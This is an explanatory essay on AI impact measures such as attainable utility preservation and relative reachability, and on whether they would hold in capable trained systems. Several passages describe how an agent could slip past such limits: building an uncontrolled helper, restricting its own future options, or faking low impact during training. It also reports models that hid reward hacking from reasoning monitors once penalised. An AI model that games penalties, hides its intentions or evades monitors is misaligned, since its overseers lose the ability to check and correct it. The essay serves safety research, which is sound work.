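Armstrong's post raises a more direct objection. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands at the edge. The fastest way is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Whether the robot can undo the damage depends on what people want from the bucket:

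| What people want | Undoing the damage |
|---|---|
| Some water | Easy: refill the bucket from the pool |
| An exact balance of salts for an industrial process | Difficult and laborious |
| The water from a dead husband's last bath | Impossible |

The robot's action and its physical effects are the same in all three cases. Armstrong concluded that any measure of reversibility or low impact needs some information about human preferences.

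Turner answered in the comments that kicking the bucket would disturb the agent's ability to achieve most goals, so an AUP agent would walk around it, at no risk to anyone. Armstrong replied that this can't be a general policy, because almost every action causes an irreparable loss for some possible goal, and an agent that avoided all such losses would never act. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when.

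Krakovna suggested handling part of this with the penalty's weight. If there is a fire at the other end of the pool, the designers can set a low weight, and the robot will run through. That works, but it relies on the designers' judgement that the fire matters more than the bucket.

Michael Cohen's reply needs no such judgement. If a salt mixture is expensive to replace, spilling it sets back every goal that depends on it by roughly the cost of replacing it. AUP should therefore penalize the robot more for spilling an expensive mixture than a cheap one. This works well for the industrial bucket but doesn't help the widow, because the bathwater is useless for nearly every goal except hers.

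In Hobson's higher-stakes version, water with the wrong salts will later make a nuclear reactor explode. The two buckets still look alike, but their consequences differ by a huge amount of energy. An agent that predicts the explosion can register it without asking anyone what they care about.

These replies suggest that a value-agnostic measure can detect a loss if the loss has large physical or practical consequences, but not if it matters only because of what it means to someone. That is a serious defect for a household robot but matters less for a safeguard against catastrophe. Turner said the whole discussion missed the point, which was to stop the agent from taking power away from people. Refuting him would require a catastrophic version of the bucket example, in which a change ruins the future for people but leaves an agent about as able as before to achieve most other goals.

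### Three requirements that may conflict

Rohin Shah, then at UC Berkeley, stated the general worry as a conflict between three requirements for an impact measure:

- *Objectivity*: it does not depend on human values.
- *Safety*: it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- *Usefulness*: the agent can still do worthwhile things.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to satisfy together. Shah's example was a penalty of 1.01 on everything except doing nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 point, the agent never acts, so the penalty is objective and safe (if doing nothing is safe) but useless. Having no penalty is objective and useful but unsafe. A penalty based on perfect knowledge of human values could be safe and useful, but it wouldn't be objective.

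Shah expects all three to conflict because impact is different from value. A cure and a new disease may both change billions of lives. If a measure gives them similar numbers, a limit strict enough to prevent the new disease will also prevent the cure. As a test, he suggested asking an AUP agent to design a robot that cares for elderly people. He suspected that the agent would either be unable to do so or, with some version of the goal, would cause a catastrophe, partly because people might use the design to build a dangerous AI.

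Shah said he had not proved this, and Turner urged caution about any claim covering all possible measures. Turner argued that researchers had already solved several impact-measure problems that once looked impossible, and that it is easy to confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it".

Turner also thought that human judgement could influence an AUP agent without being part of the measure. People will switch the agent off if they dislike what it is doing. Since being switched off would greatly change its auxiliary values, the agent has a reason to prefer actions they approve of. Shah answered that this would capture only some of what people want, and that if the effect were strong, he would regard AUP as a form of value learning. Turner replied that the designers still wouldn't have to supply any learned values. This difference matters for shared failure, because people with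 an off switch can object to harms that were missing from the training data, as long as they notice them in time.

*Reframing Impact* lists three requirements for a good impact measure and credits Shah with suggesting them. The measure should be easy to specify, assign high impact to catastrophes, and assign low impact to reasonable plans. The first requirement is weaker than requiring the measure to be "objective", because it allows a little information about values, which "objective" rules out.

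Turner also argued against putting too much information about human values into an impact measure. A measure could score every change by how much better or worse off it leaves people, giving −3 for a broken vase and +500 for a cured patient. An agent that maximized this score would do what people want without needing any other objective, so building the measure would be as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. This argument depends on the plus and minus signs. A measure that gave 3 and 500 without showing which change was the loss would contain a lot of information about values but could not serve as an objective. A wide range of measures is therefore possible between those that use no information about values and those that need all of it.

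### Why a little information might be enough

*Reframing Impact* explains people's sense of impact as a change in their ability to get what they want. One reader argued that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate such a change. If value learning had advanced enough to provide that understanding, the reader found it unclear what the impact measure would add.

Turner replied that this was a theory of why events seem important to people, not a calculation for the agent to perform. AUP tracks the agent's abilities instead. The dilemma therefore applies to measures that try to estimate the impact on people directly. Such a measure might be the natural way to deal with the robot that locks a room and keeps the key.

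Another reader argued, and Turner agreed, that even a measure built on learned values would not need to be as accurate as an objective. An agent maximizes its objective, so a small omission there can lead to a very large loss, but it does not pursue its auxiliary goals. If ten auxiliary goals each lose 1 point when a factory burns down, and the designers forget one of them, the total loss falls from 10 to 9, and the agent still has a strong reason to prevent the fire. An omission is serious only when no other goal in the set depends on the same thing. If only one goal depends on the widow's bathwater and the designers leave that goal out, the penalty for spilling it drops to zero.

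The experiments in *Conservative Agency* support this. Turner and colleagues found that AUP tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal even when that goal was not in the auxiliary set. They reasoned that five random goals would not have been enough if success at different goals were unrelated. However, nearly every random goal in those simple grid worlds concerned something relevant.

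For more complex worlds, Turner and colleagues suggested auxiliary goals with some relevance to the task. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, and use these three skills as its auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The agent would incur penalties for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with equipment. The choice of training tasks brings in information about human values, though far less than a full description of what people want.

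On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, but that having one that is both isn't very important. The measure only needs to be easier to build than a complete account of human values. Human preferences could enter through the description of the world or through extra weight on the options people care about most. Armstrong agreed that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small change.

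Krakovna's criterion makes impact measures more practical, but it doesn't ensure that they fail independently of value learning. Suppose the measure needs only a short list of important features, and the company gets the list from the same raters who overlooked the slow pollution. The list is much easier to produce than a full objective, but it also leaves out the pollution. For a safeguard, the source of the information and the ways it might be wrong matter more than the amount.

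Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in the comments on Arbital's entry. Christiano proposed that an agent should learn to predict which changes people would call problematic and avoid those, so nobody would need to define impact by hand. If the agent couldn't learn the complicated idea of an important change, it could fall back on the simpler idea of a big change. For example, if 1% of big changes are important, it could treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important.

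Yudkowsky worried that the learned idea would fail in some strange case when the agent gained new options, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He did not expect human checks to make up for this. In his example, ten people can make 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones in a day. If the AI ranks the catastrophic action as only the 1,000th most worrying, they will not check it. An explicit definition would at least let designers look for its weak points in advance. This favours Turner's approach even if the definition contains some information about values, because a rule that people understand is less likely to fail for the same reason as a learned objective.

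### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

An agent can learn something about human values without asking anyone by looking at how people have already arranged their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for this. In its example, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been walking around. A fragile vase in the middle is still intact, which suggests that Alice has been avoiding it.

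The method works in four steps:

1. The robot observes the current state, s₀. It already knows how the world works and has a list of features, such as the number of broken vases.
2. It considers a possible set of weights θ on these features and predicts how Alice would have behaved if they described her preferences. The model assumes that she nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random between similar ones.
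3. It calculates the probability that she would have left the room in state s₀, adding up all the possible histories.
4. It adjusts θ to make that probability as high as possible, also taking into account which weights were plausible beforehand.

In symbols, the quantity in the third step is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ).

The robot then maximizes the inferred reward plus a multiple of the one its designers specified.

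An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she would break it on half of her trips if she didn't care, and on 1% of them if she did. After one trip, the vase is about twice as likely to be intact if she cares. After five trips, it is about 30 times as likely.

Shah and colleagues compared the method with relative reachability, using an inaction baseline, and with an agent that followed the specified objective alone:

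| Test | Specified objective alone | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train that needs a new battery, stated in the objective | Passes | Passes only with a small penalty | Passes |
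| Train that needs a new battery, not stated | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The battery tests address Armstrong's point that an agent must sometimes make irreversible changes. Relative reachability penalizes the robot for using up a battery. The other method starts from a room where the train is running and one battery is already used up, and infers from this that Alice wanted the train to run.

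In the last test, Alice never went near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The method therefore inferred almost nothing about broken vases, and the robot broke one. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase, and it avoided the vase.

Krakovna has cited this work as an example of a measure that needs human preferences but is easier to obtain than a full set of values. It uses no ratings or instructions, so it could detect preferences that raters overlooked. If a factory town has kept its river clean for 50 years when dumping waste would have been cheaper, that is evidence that people care about the river, even if no rater mentioned it.

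But the method is still a form of value learning, and its model of Alice is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't justify. Shah and colleagues also call it unrealistic to write the features by hand and to give the robot complete knowledge of how the world works.

Another limitation matters more for catastrophes. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but the method would not infer this preference because they did nothing to put the oxygen there. Shah and colleagues note that such gaps may become important for more capable systems. A value-agnostic measure has an advantage here because removing the oxygen would make a vast number of states unreachable and many goals harder to achieve, even if no one had ever acted to protect it.

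### How much each measure needs to know

The measures differ both in how much they need to know about human values and in how likely they are to share value learning's mistakes:

| Measure | What designers have to supply | What could defeat it | Would the same error defeat value learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's variables | A very large set of facts to track, and any exemptions | No variable registers the harm | Only if the designers overlook the same thing in both |
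| Relative reachability | A way of dividing the world into states, perhaps with weights | The states ignore the harm, or record so much that it makes no difference | Yes, if both depend on the same learned features |
| AUP with random goals | What the goals can refer to | The harm leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged | Usually not |
| AUP with goals from earlier tasks | A choice of tasks | None of the tasks depended on what the agent damages | Sometimes |
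| Shah and colleagues' method | Features and a model of human behaviour | The model is wrong, or people never had a chance to cause the harm | Often |

AUP with random goals comes closest to Turner's claim, but even there someone has to make sure the goals aren't mostly about air molecules. This requires much less knowledge than value learning, and a different kind. Value learning tends to go wrong where people's behaviour is ambiguous, as with the smoker who keeps trying to quit, but hardly anyone disagrees about whether the position of a single air molecule matters. A system could badly misjudge what the smoker wants and still have a sensible list of things to ignore.

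Mistakes in that list can still be dangerous. If the list leaves out too much, the measure won't count the poison gas. If it leaves out too little, every action gets about the same large penalty and the agent does nothing. Designers who want some work from the agent will then lower the penalty's weight until it acts, and the penalty will do little to steer it from drastic plans to modest ones.

The source of the description also matters. Krakovna's household robot would take its features from the same network that learned its tasks. If that network had never learned to represent poison gas, neither the objective nor the impact measure could account for it, even with perfectly random auxiliary goals. To keep both from failing for the same reason, designers would have to get the description from another source, such as physical quantities like energy and temperature, or a model trained on different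 data.

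## Would the limit hold in a very capable trained system?

An impact measure built on sensible features can still fail in a very capable system. The formula may give a low penalty to a catastrophic plan, and a clever agent may find that plan. Or the formula may be right, but training may produce a system that doesn't try to keep the penalty low. Better mathematics might fix the first problem, but not the second.

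### Acting through a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can exploit this by leaving the work to a second machine. In his grid world, a robot starts near the parts of a helper robot and earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and it incurs a penalty whenever its ability to do so changes.

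With the red button close by, the robot can avoid the penalty like this:

1. It assembles the helper. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its measured ability stays the same and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the helper to wait for two turns and then do whatever best serves the robot's real goal.
3. It switches the helper on. The robot could still walk to the red button before the helper moves, so the penalty is zero again.
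4. From then on, the robot does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, this never incurs a penalty, whatever the helper does.

Simulating many steps of inaction closes part of this gap, because the helper's later behaviour can then show up in the comparison. But Armstrong found that the limit still gets weaker. It was supposed to stop the robot from becoming *able* to press the red button, and now it only stops the helper from pressing it. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to shut down a power station. An agent that took over the control room would incur a large penalty. Its helper could take over the control room without triggering that penalty, as long as the helper left the station running and the agent couldn't give it orders.

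The agent avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed a shouted order to press the red button, the agent's own ability would include everything the helper could do, and the penalty would return. The agent loses little by giving up control, because it chooses the helper's program beforehand.

Limits on losing ability are much harder to get around. In another of Armstrong's examples, the helper needs the robot's legs. A robot that gives its legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty. Naiff and Goel also summarize the result as showing that a helper gets around a penalty on gaining ability but not a penalty on losing it. Armstrong therefore thought that helpers undermine AUP more than relative reachability, which counts only losses. This weakens Turner's argument, because he most wanted to prevent gains in power.

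The obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities as well as the agent's, but this requires a way to identify a helper and determine what it could do. Armstrong pointed out that a helper might be as simple as a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. One commenter added that the formula can't distinguish helpers from people. If it penalized the agent for everything that others could achieve, the agent would have a reason to hold people back.

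Helpers are the clearest case of a more general problem. AUP's penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce it by, in Armstrong's words, "adding restrictions to its own future actions". For example, a robot that disables its own steering can roll straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

Armstrong worked this out with one auxiliary goal at a time. With hundreds of goals, the agent would have to keep hundreds of measured abilities steady at once, which is much harder. He answered that a person had already found ways to do it in simple cases, and a very capable agent would have far more options. The agent also only needs a lower penalty than it would get by doing the same thing itself, not a penalty of zero.

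### Penalizing gains at the agent's own goal

Near the end of *Reframing Impact*, in 2020, Turner changed the penalty to suit superhuman agents. He started from a version whose only auxiliary goal was to stay switched on. The ability to achieve this goal is a fairly good proxy for power, because an agent with plenty of resources and nobody able to stop it is very likely to survive. But he thought a superhuman agent could gain as much power as it liked without changing its measured ability to survive. It could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent starts trying to survive, limits it to its original chance of survival.

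Turner's solution was to use the agent's own objective, R, as the auxiliary goal. An agent with a wrong objective usually wants power because power helps it achieve that objective. Penalizing the agent for becoming better at R removes this motive directly, whereas penalties based on random goals or survival only track something that tends to go with it. The agent also can't become better at R without changing its ability at the auxiliary goal, because the two are the same. The designers already know R, so they still don't need to supply any information about human values.

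After several adjustments, the penalty for action a in state s was

λ × max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

Here V is the highest total discounted reward on R that the agent can get from a state, s′ is the state after the action, and s″ is the state after doing nothing. The numerator is the ability the agent gains by acting. It leaves out the reward for the action itself, so the agent can do its task without a penalty, and it ignores losses, so the agent can also pass up opportunities without one. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step.

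Suppose a paperclip machine has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can make one paperclip per step by hand, or spend one step building a factory that makes 30 per step from then on. Once the factory is running, the best discounted total is 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300. Before the factory is built, the best total is 0.9 × 300 = 270, because building takes a step. Waiting a step first lowers this to 0.9 × 270 = 243, so the denominator is 270 − 243 = 27.

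| Action | Reward now | Best total afterwards | Gain over doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one paperclip by hand | 1 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the factory | 0 | 300 | 30 | 1.11λ |

At any weight above about 234, the machine makes paperclips by hand and never builds the factory. The example also shows why Turner changed the scale. An agent that can already build a factory at any time gains only 30 points of ability by doing so. Ordinary AUP would divide that gain by the value of doing nothing, giving a penalty of only 0.12λ, and the penalty would tend to shrink further as agents became more capable.

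Turner tried the new penalty in the grid world with the off switch. Model-free AUP had left the switch alone only at penalty weights above 1, where it stopped doing its task. The own-goal version left the switch alone at weights above 0.125, and it incurred no penalty for finishing the task. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test.

It did not solve the helper problem. Armstrong, building on a point by a LessWrong user called Ofer, described a helper that takes, say, ten steps to build. If the agent finishes on time, the helper first holds the agent back for one step and then pursues R. If the agent pauses once and finishes a step late, the helper pursues R immediately. Either way, the helper starts pursuing R at the same moment, so at every step building is worth exactly as much as pausing, and the measured gain is zero. Once the helper is running, the agent can choose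 to do nothing, which also incurs no penalty.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that the root problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and he wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so. He also conceded that because the penalty exempts immediate reward, it is safe only if an agent that maximizes its reward at each step is safe, a gap the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had pointed out to him. He acknowledged that an agent might also commit itself to permanent inaction as early as possible, or build a helper just to smooth out small changes in its abilities.

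Krakovna had a more basic objection. Suppose an AI in a biology laboratory has the job of designing new viruses, and one escapes and causes a pandemic. The own-goal penalty ignores the pandemic because it doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, but discourages reading a biology textbook, which does. A penalty on random goals could at least register what the pandemic destroys. Turner replied that he had set out to deal with power-seeking first, because a system smart enough to be dangerous would avoid smaller damage as long as people still had power over it. That answer depends on his conjecture that catastrophes come mainly from power-seeking. Krakovna doubted this because the other global disasters people worry about, such as pandemics and accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world.

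Shah asked what it means to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a better source of steel. Turner said these were good questions. He still thought there was a natural idea behind his formula, but he accepted that Shah and others had made good arguments that the equations did not work as well as he wanted.

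He was not very discouraged. People had declared AUP doomed several times before, and each time the problem turned out to be a design choice he could change. He said he would be surprised if the helper problem were the one that couldn't be solved, though he admitted that it had survived all his other improvements and that there was a decent chance no simple, airtight formula exists. This record shows that researchers can repair the formula when someone finds a gap. That is less reassuring for a safeguard against catastrophe, because a very capable agent may find the next gap before its designers do.

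### When training doesn't instil the penalty

Turner was imagining an agent that takes a written reward function and works out the best plan for it, so he could say that designers know its objective. Developers of language-model agents instead train a neural network, using rewards to adjust it, and then have to find out what it has learned to pursue. *Inner alignment* is the question of whether the network pursues what training rewarded or something else that happened to score well.

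In a response to Turner's sequence, Hubinger argued that an impact penalty does little for inner alignment. Designers normally apply the penalty by adding it to the score that training optimizes. If the trained system doesn't pursue that score, changing the score "doesn't do very much".

Suppose designers train the parcel robot with a perfect impact penalty, in rooms where everything breakable stands on the floor. Training could produce a robot that limits its impact, or one that only steers around objects on the floor. Both would get the same rewards and penalties in every training room, so training wouldn't favor the first. The robot is then used in a house where the parcel and a vase are on the same tablecloth. If training has produced the second robot, it may pull the cloth to get the parcel, even if this would break the vase. The penalty for this would be high, but the robot doesn't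 use the penalty to choose its actions.

Worse, a very capable system might understand the penalty perfectly, keep its impact low during training so that its developers don't alter it, and stop afterwards. Early faking of good behaviour, one of Dung and Mai's seven conditions, could therefore defeat a trained impact penalty too.

Hubinger allowed one exception. Adding the penalty could change which kind of system training finds most easily, and the new one might happen to be aligned. He was skeptical of relying on this because it seems hard to know whether it has worked. In SafeLife, side effects fell on all four tasks, which is some evidence that a penalty can have a useful effect on a trained network. However, those agents were tested in the same environments they trained in, so a network that had learned a narrow habit would look just like one that had learned to limit its impact.

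The objection matters for the penalty's independence from the objective as much as for its effectiveness. AUP's formula needs no information about human values, but a penalty taught in the same training run as the objective can still fail along with it. Suppose training instils a wrong objective in 10% of runs, and in 80% of those it also fails to instil the penalty. If the formula is right 70% of the time, the agent has a wrong objective and no working limit in 8.6% of all runs. Most of the work on impact measures has gone into the formula, but improving it until it is right 99% of the time reduces the 8.6% only to 8.0%. Halving the rate at which the penalty fails to take hold, from 80% to 40%, reduces the 8.6% to 5.8% even with the original formula.

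### Turner's later view of reward

Turner later rejected the picture of training behind much of this work. The copies of his impact-measure posts on his website now open with a notice that they treat reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception that he says can "seriously damage" a reader's understanding of how AI works. He writes that reward "chisels circuits into the AI", and that in many cases it is more like a learning rate for a single example, a number that sets how strongly that example changes the network.

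On this view, a network trained on reward minus an impact penalty does not necessarily have the goal of getting reward or avoiding the penalty. The penalty weakens whatever computations led to the penalized actions in training, which might be computations for seeking power or a habit of touching green cells. The network's behavior in a new situation depends on the computations that remain, which nobody can infer from the formula.

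This undercuts calculations that assume the trained system compares its gains with its penalties, including the ranges of safe weights in *Reframing Impact*. Those calculations still apply to a system that explicitly scores its plans. The same correction also weakens one argument for the original worry. The theorems about optimal policies show what is best for most reward functions, but a network that isn't trying to maximize its reward function need not behave like the optimal policy for it. The network could still pursue some other goal for which power is useful.

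### Training that changed what a model wrote

In a recent case at Google, training changed what a model showed in its reasoning more than it changed the model's behaviour. Google wanted to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. It analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on this text, and measured reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score without properly doing the task (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

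During the run, language about hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, so that training could not put direct pressure on it. The amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the main run, although that run was not part of any released model.

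OpenAI had found a similar pattern in 2025. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of an unreleased model as it worked on coding tasks. When they penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Neither company was testing an impact penalty. In both cases, training acted on what the models wrote about their actions, while an impact penalty acts on the actions' predicted effects. If those predictions are accurate, a system can only reduce its penalty by having less impact. But in a complicated environment, designers have to estimate impact from sources such as camera images, logs, or the system's own description of its plan. Training would then reward low estimates, which a system can produce either by doing less or by making what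 it does harder to see.

### Moving the limit outside training

To keep its models' written reasoning informative, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a company statement quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The same concern applies to impact measures. A measure kept out of training can still reveal that training went wrong, but if the designers train on that measure, a low reading may only mean that the system has learned to produce low readings.

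Designers can therefore apply the limit after training, using a separate program that chooses among the actions the network proposes, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. This doesn't require the network to have learned to avoid the penalty, just as a speed limiter on a car doesn't require the driver's agreement. It is the most direct answer to Hubinger's objection, and it removes a dependence on what the network has learned that a value-agnostic formula leaves in place.

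It also makes the limit depend on parts that must work even if the network's outputs can't be trusted. The limit requires predictions of each action's effects, and if the network supplies them, a wrong objective could lead it to supply misleading ones. Separate models avoid that problem, but models trained on similar data may miss the same effects. The network also still chooses which actions to propose, so it might divide a drastic plan into steps that each look much like the cautious alternative. One of those steps could be building a helper whose program nobody inspects.

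*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an interlock, outside the agent's reward, that shuts the agent down when its projected power, U_p, exceeds a fixed maximum, U_max. Unlike AUP, the interlock measures the agent and its helpers together. If a planned helper would make the combination too powerful, the interlock stops the agent before it can finish building it.

It is more dangerous if the agent and helper together cross the limit after the helper has started. The interlock then stops the agent, but the helper keeps running. The helper probably has no interlock, because the agent built it to score better on its objective and had no reason to include one. Holtman described the general problem of stopping such helpers in an emergency as unsolved. Moving the limit outside training therefore works against a system that isn't deterred by the penalty, but only partly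 against one that delegates its work to a helper.

### Checking whether an optimizer favours some goals

Hubinger thought the mathematics of AUP would be more useful for inspecting a trained system than for limiting it. Suppose researchers could look inside a network and separate its objective from its *optimization procedure*, the part that finds a way to achieve a given objective. They could then check the objective for properties such as corrigibility. They would also want to know that the procedure is *value-neutral*, meaning it works about equally well for any objective it might be given.

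The second check matters even if nobody is deceived. A procedure might be very good at raising advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, and poor at improving a community's well-being. If people used it for both purposes, the results would gradually favor revenue over well-being, even though the objectives they gave it were exactly what they wanted.

Hubinger proposed this measure:

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev({V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) | y ∈ Y}).

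Y is a set of objectives, and f(y) is the policy that the procedure f produces when given objective y. V_y is the expected discounted value of a policy according to y, and no-op is the policy of doing nothing. For each objective, the formula subtracts the value of no-op from the value of f(y). It then takes the standard deviation of these differences, which measures how unevenly the procedure benefits the objectives. Despite the name, a lower number means a more neutral procedure.

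AUP's penalty is close to an average of absolute changes, so the two measures can give very different answers about the same gains:

| Procedure | Gains for three objectives | Average absolute change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and even | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Weak and uneven | 1, 5, 9 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Powerful and even | 500, 500, 500 | 500 | 0 |

The last row shows that the neutrality check can't replace an impact limit. A procedure that could take over the world equally well for any objective would get a perfect score. All the protection would then have to come from checking the objective, so the neutrality check is more an improvement to the main method than a safeguard for when that method fails.

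Hubinger listed several problems that he had not solved. The formula requires the value of an entire policy across all the situations the system will meet in use, and researchers can't sample those in advance. It also requires a set Y containing all the values that people care about, so it still needs information about human values, although nobody has to say which of them is correct. The values in Y must also be measured in comparable units. Any procedure can help someone who wants paperclips much more than someone who wants perpetual motion machines, and the formula would count that difference as favouritism unless the designers corrected for it. Hubinger had not run any experiments and wanted to see some.

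A commenter objected that a deceptive system might behave neutrally whenever it detected that someone was computing the measure. Hubinger answered that the check should examine the algorithm inside the network, not the network's outputs. But he accepted that the deception could still work unless researchers had some guarantee that the system was *myopic*, meaning it didn't plan beyond its immediate task.

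Shah did not expect researchers to be able to separate a network's objective cleanly from its optimization procedure, and he wasn't sure that value-neutral optimization makes sense apart from a particular environment. If he is right, researchers would have no separate procedure f to put into the formula. Hubinger agreed that some procedures work better for some values than for others, but didn't think the difference was that bad.

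## Would an agent limited in this way be useful enough to matter?

Many people in the field doubted that an impact limit would help much, even if researchers solved these problems and the limit held in a very capable agent. In 2019 the grantmaker Oliver Habryka recommended funding Turner's research, but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner then asked other researchers for their best reasons for pessimism and began with a list of his own. Most of the reasons concerned what people would do with a limited agent and whether the danger would come from a single agent.

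### Work that is supposed to change the world

Some of the most valuable tasks are meant to have large effects. Suppose a cure for a disease has a measured impact of 500 from the patients who recover and 5 from everything else. A cap that allows the cure must be at least 505, so it also allows a disaster with an impact of 400.

An example in Arbital's entry on low impact suggests a solution. An agent has to paint all cars pink but otherwise affect the world as little as possible. If the designers of the medical agent exempt the intended effect in the same way, a cap of 10 allows the cure and forbids the disaster. But they then have to decide which consequences belong to the task, which requires some knowledge of what people want. Turner suspected, with low confidence, that designers can have only two of these three things: large effects, no prepared description of the world, and few or no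 assumptions about human values. If so, AUP would be suited to small good effects.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, made a point that makes small effects look less useful too. Dai distinguished proposals for an AI that is safe for general use from proposals for one that is safe enough for work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. AUP aims for the second, lower standard, because it tries to prevent catastrophic side effects but may allow lesser ones. Dai concluded that if AUP were all that made an AI safe, people couldn't safely use that AI to invent a better widget or advance someone's career.

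If each job the agent does carries a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage, the expected cost is $100,000 per job. That is too much for a widget design worth $50,000, but it is justified for work that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million, which saves about 8,000 lives on average.

However, work on catastrophic risk may also require large effects. Christiano wanted AI systems to help design and enforce agreements on dangerous technology, negotiate, and improve institutions. An agent that did any of this well would change what large numbers of people can achieve.

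Turner hoped that a limited agent could instead answer technical questions, including how to align more powerful systems. The large effects would come from people using the answers. Turner later argued that if people build a high-impact AI from such answers, the responsibility is theirs, because the limited agent has not changed what they can achieve. This argument keeps the definition of low impact consistent, but it makes safety depend on whether people can judge the answers.

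Christiano described that problem in an interview. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything they don't understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do. An impact limit restricts what the agent does directly, but it doesn't help people choose between these options.

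### Who keeps the limit on

A limited agent gets less done, so its developer has a reason to loosen the limit. Turner also noted that the measure takes extra computing power and time to implement, and that training takes longer if developers start with a tight limit and relax it slowly, as he recommended. The alignment researcher Abram Demski compared the result to giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other, then trying to get them to leave it near the safe end. He would have preferred a method whose safest setting also got people the most of what they wanted. As a backup he favoured mild optimization, such as quantilizers, but he acknowledged that the same objection applies to it, since raising a quantilizer's fraction q makes it safer but less effective.

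*Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk by David Krueger, attributes the problem partly to developers not having enough reason to invest in safety, which is expensive and a common good. Suppose loosening an agent's impact limit would earn a company $50 million and add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected cost to everyone is $1 billion. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million, and it can still expect to profit from loosening the limit.

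Turner thought the first developer to set the limit too loose, or to discard it, "ends the game". If ten developers each have a 5% chance of doing so in any year, and they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do it within a year and a 79% chance within three years. Their decisions would probably not be independent, because a developer that gained a lead by dropping its limit would give the others a reason to follow.

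Even after one defection, the other limits still reduce risk. If each unlimited system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% with one such system and about 65% with ten. Turner's phrase fits best if an unlimited system with a wrong objective would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

Competition can also make the objective and the limit fail together, because a company afraid of falling behind may rush its objective and loosen its limit. The safeguard matters most when people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, and developers are more likely to release AI in that situation if they are racing each other. A company with time to set a careful limit would also have time to test its objective thoroughly, so it would need the limit less.

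Limits on everyday damage should survive competition better than limits on catastrophic damage, because customers bear everyday damage themselves and can choose another product. Kovalenko and Redchych cite two tools that set such limits: Progent, which gives each of an agent's tool calls only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. But even these limits are under competitive pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes incidents with AI agents to immature safety practices and to tradeoffs between capability and security. A developer would have even less reason to give up capability to prevent a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

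### Losing control without a large event

Christiano objected that the likely bad outcome would involve no action that an impact limit could stop. He expected increasingly powerful AI to make the world change faster and become more complex, until people had to rely on AI to achieve anything and could no longer choose their own direction. He asked in what sense this would involve more impact than the behaviour the AI's designers intended.

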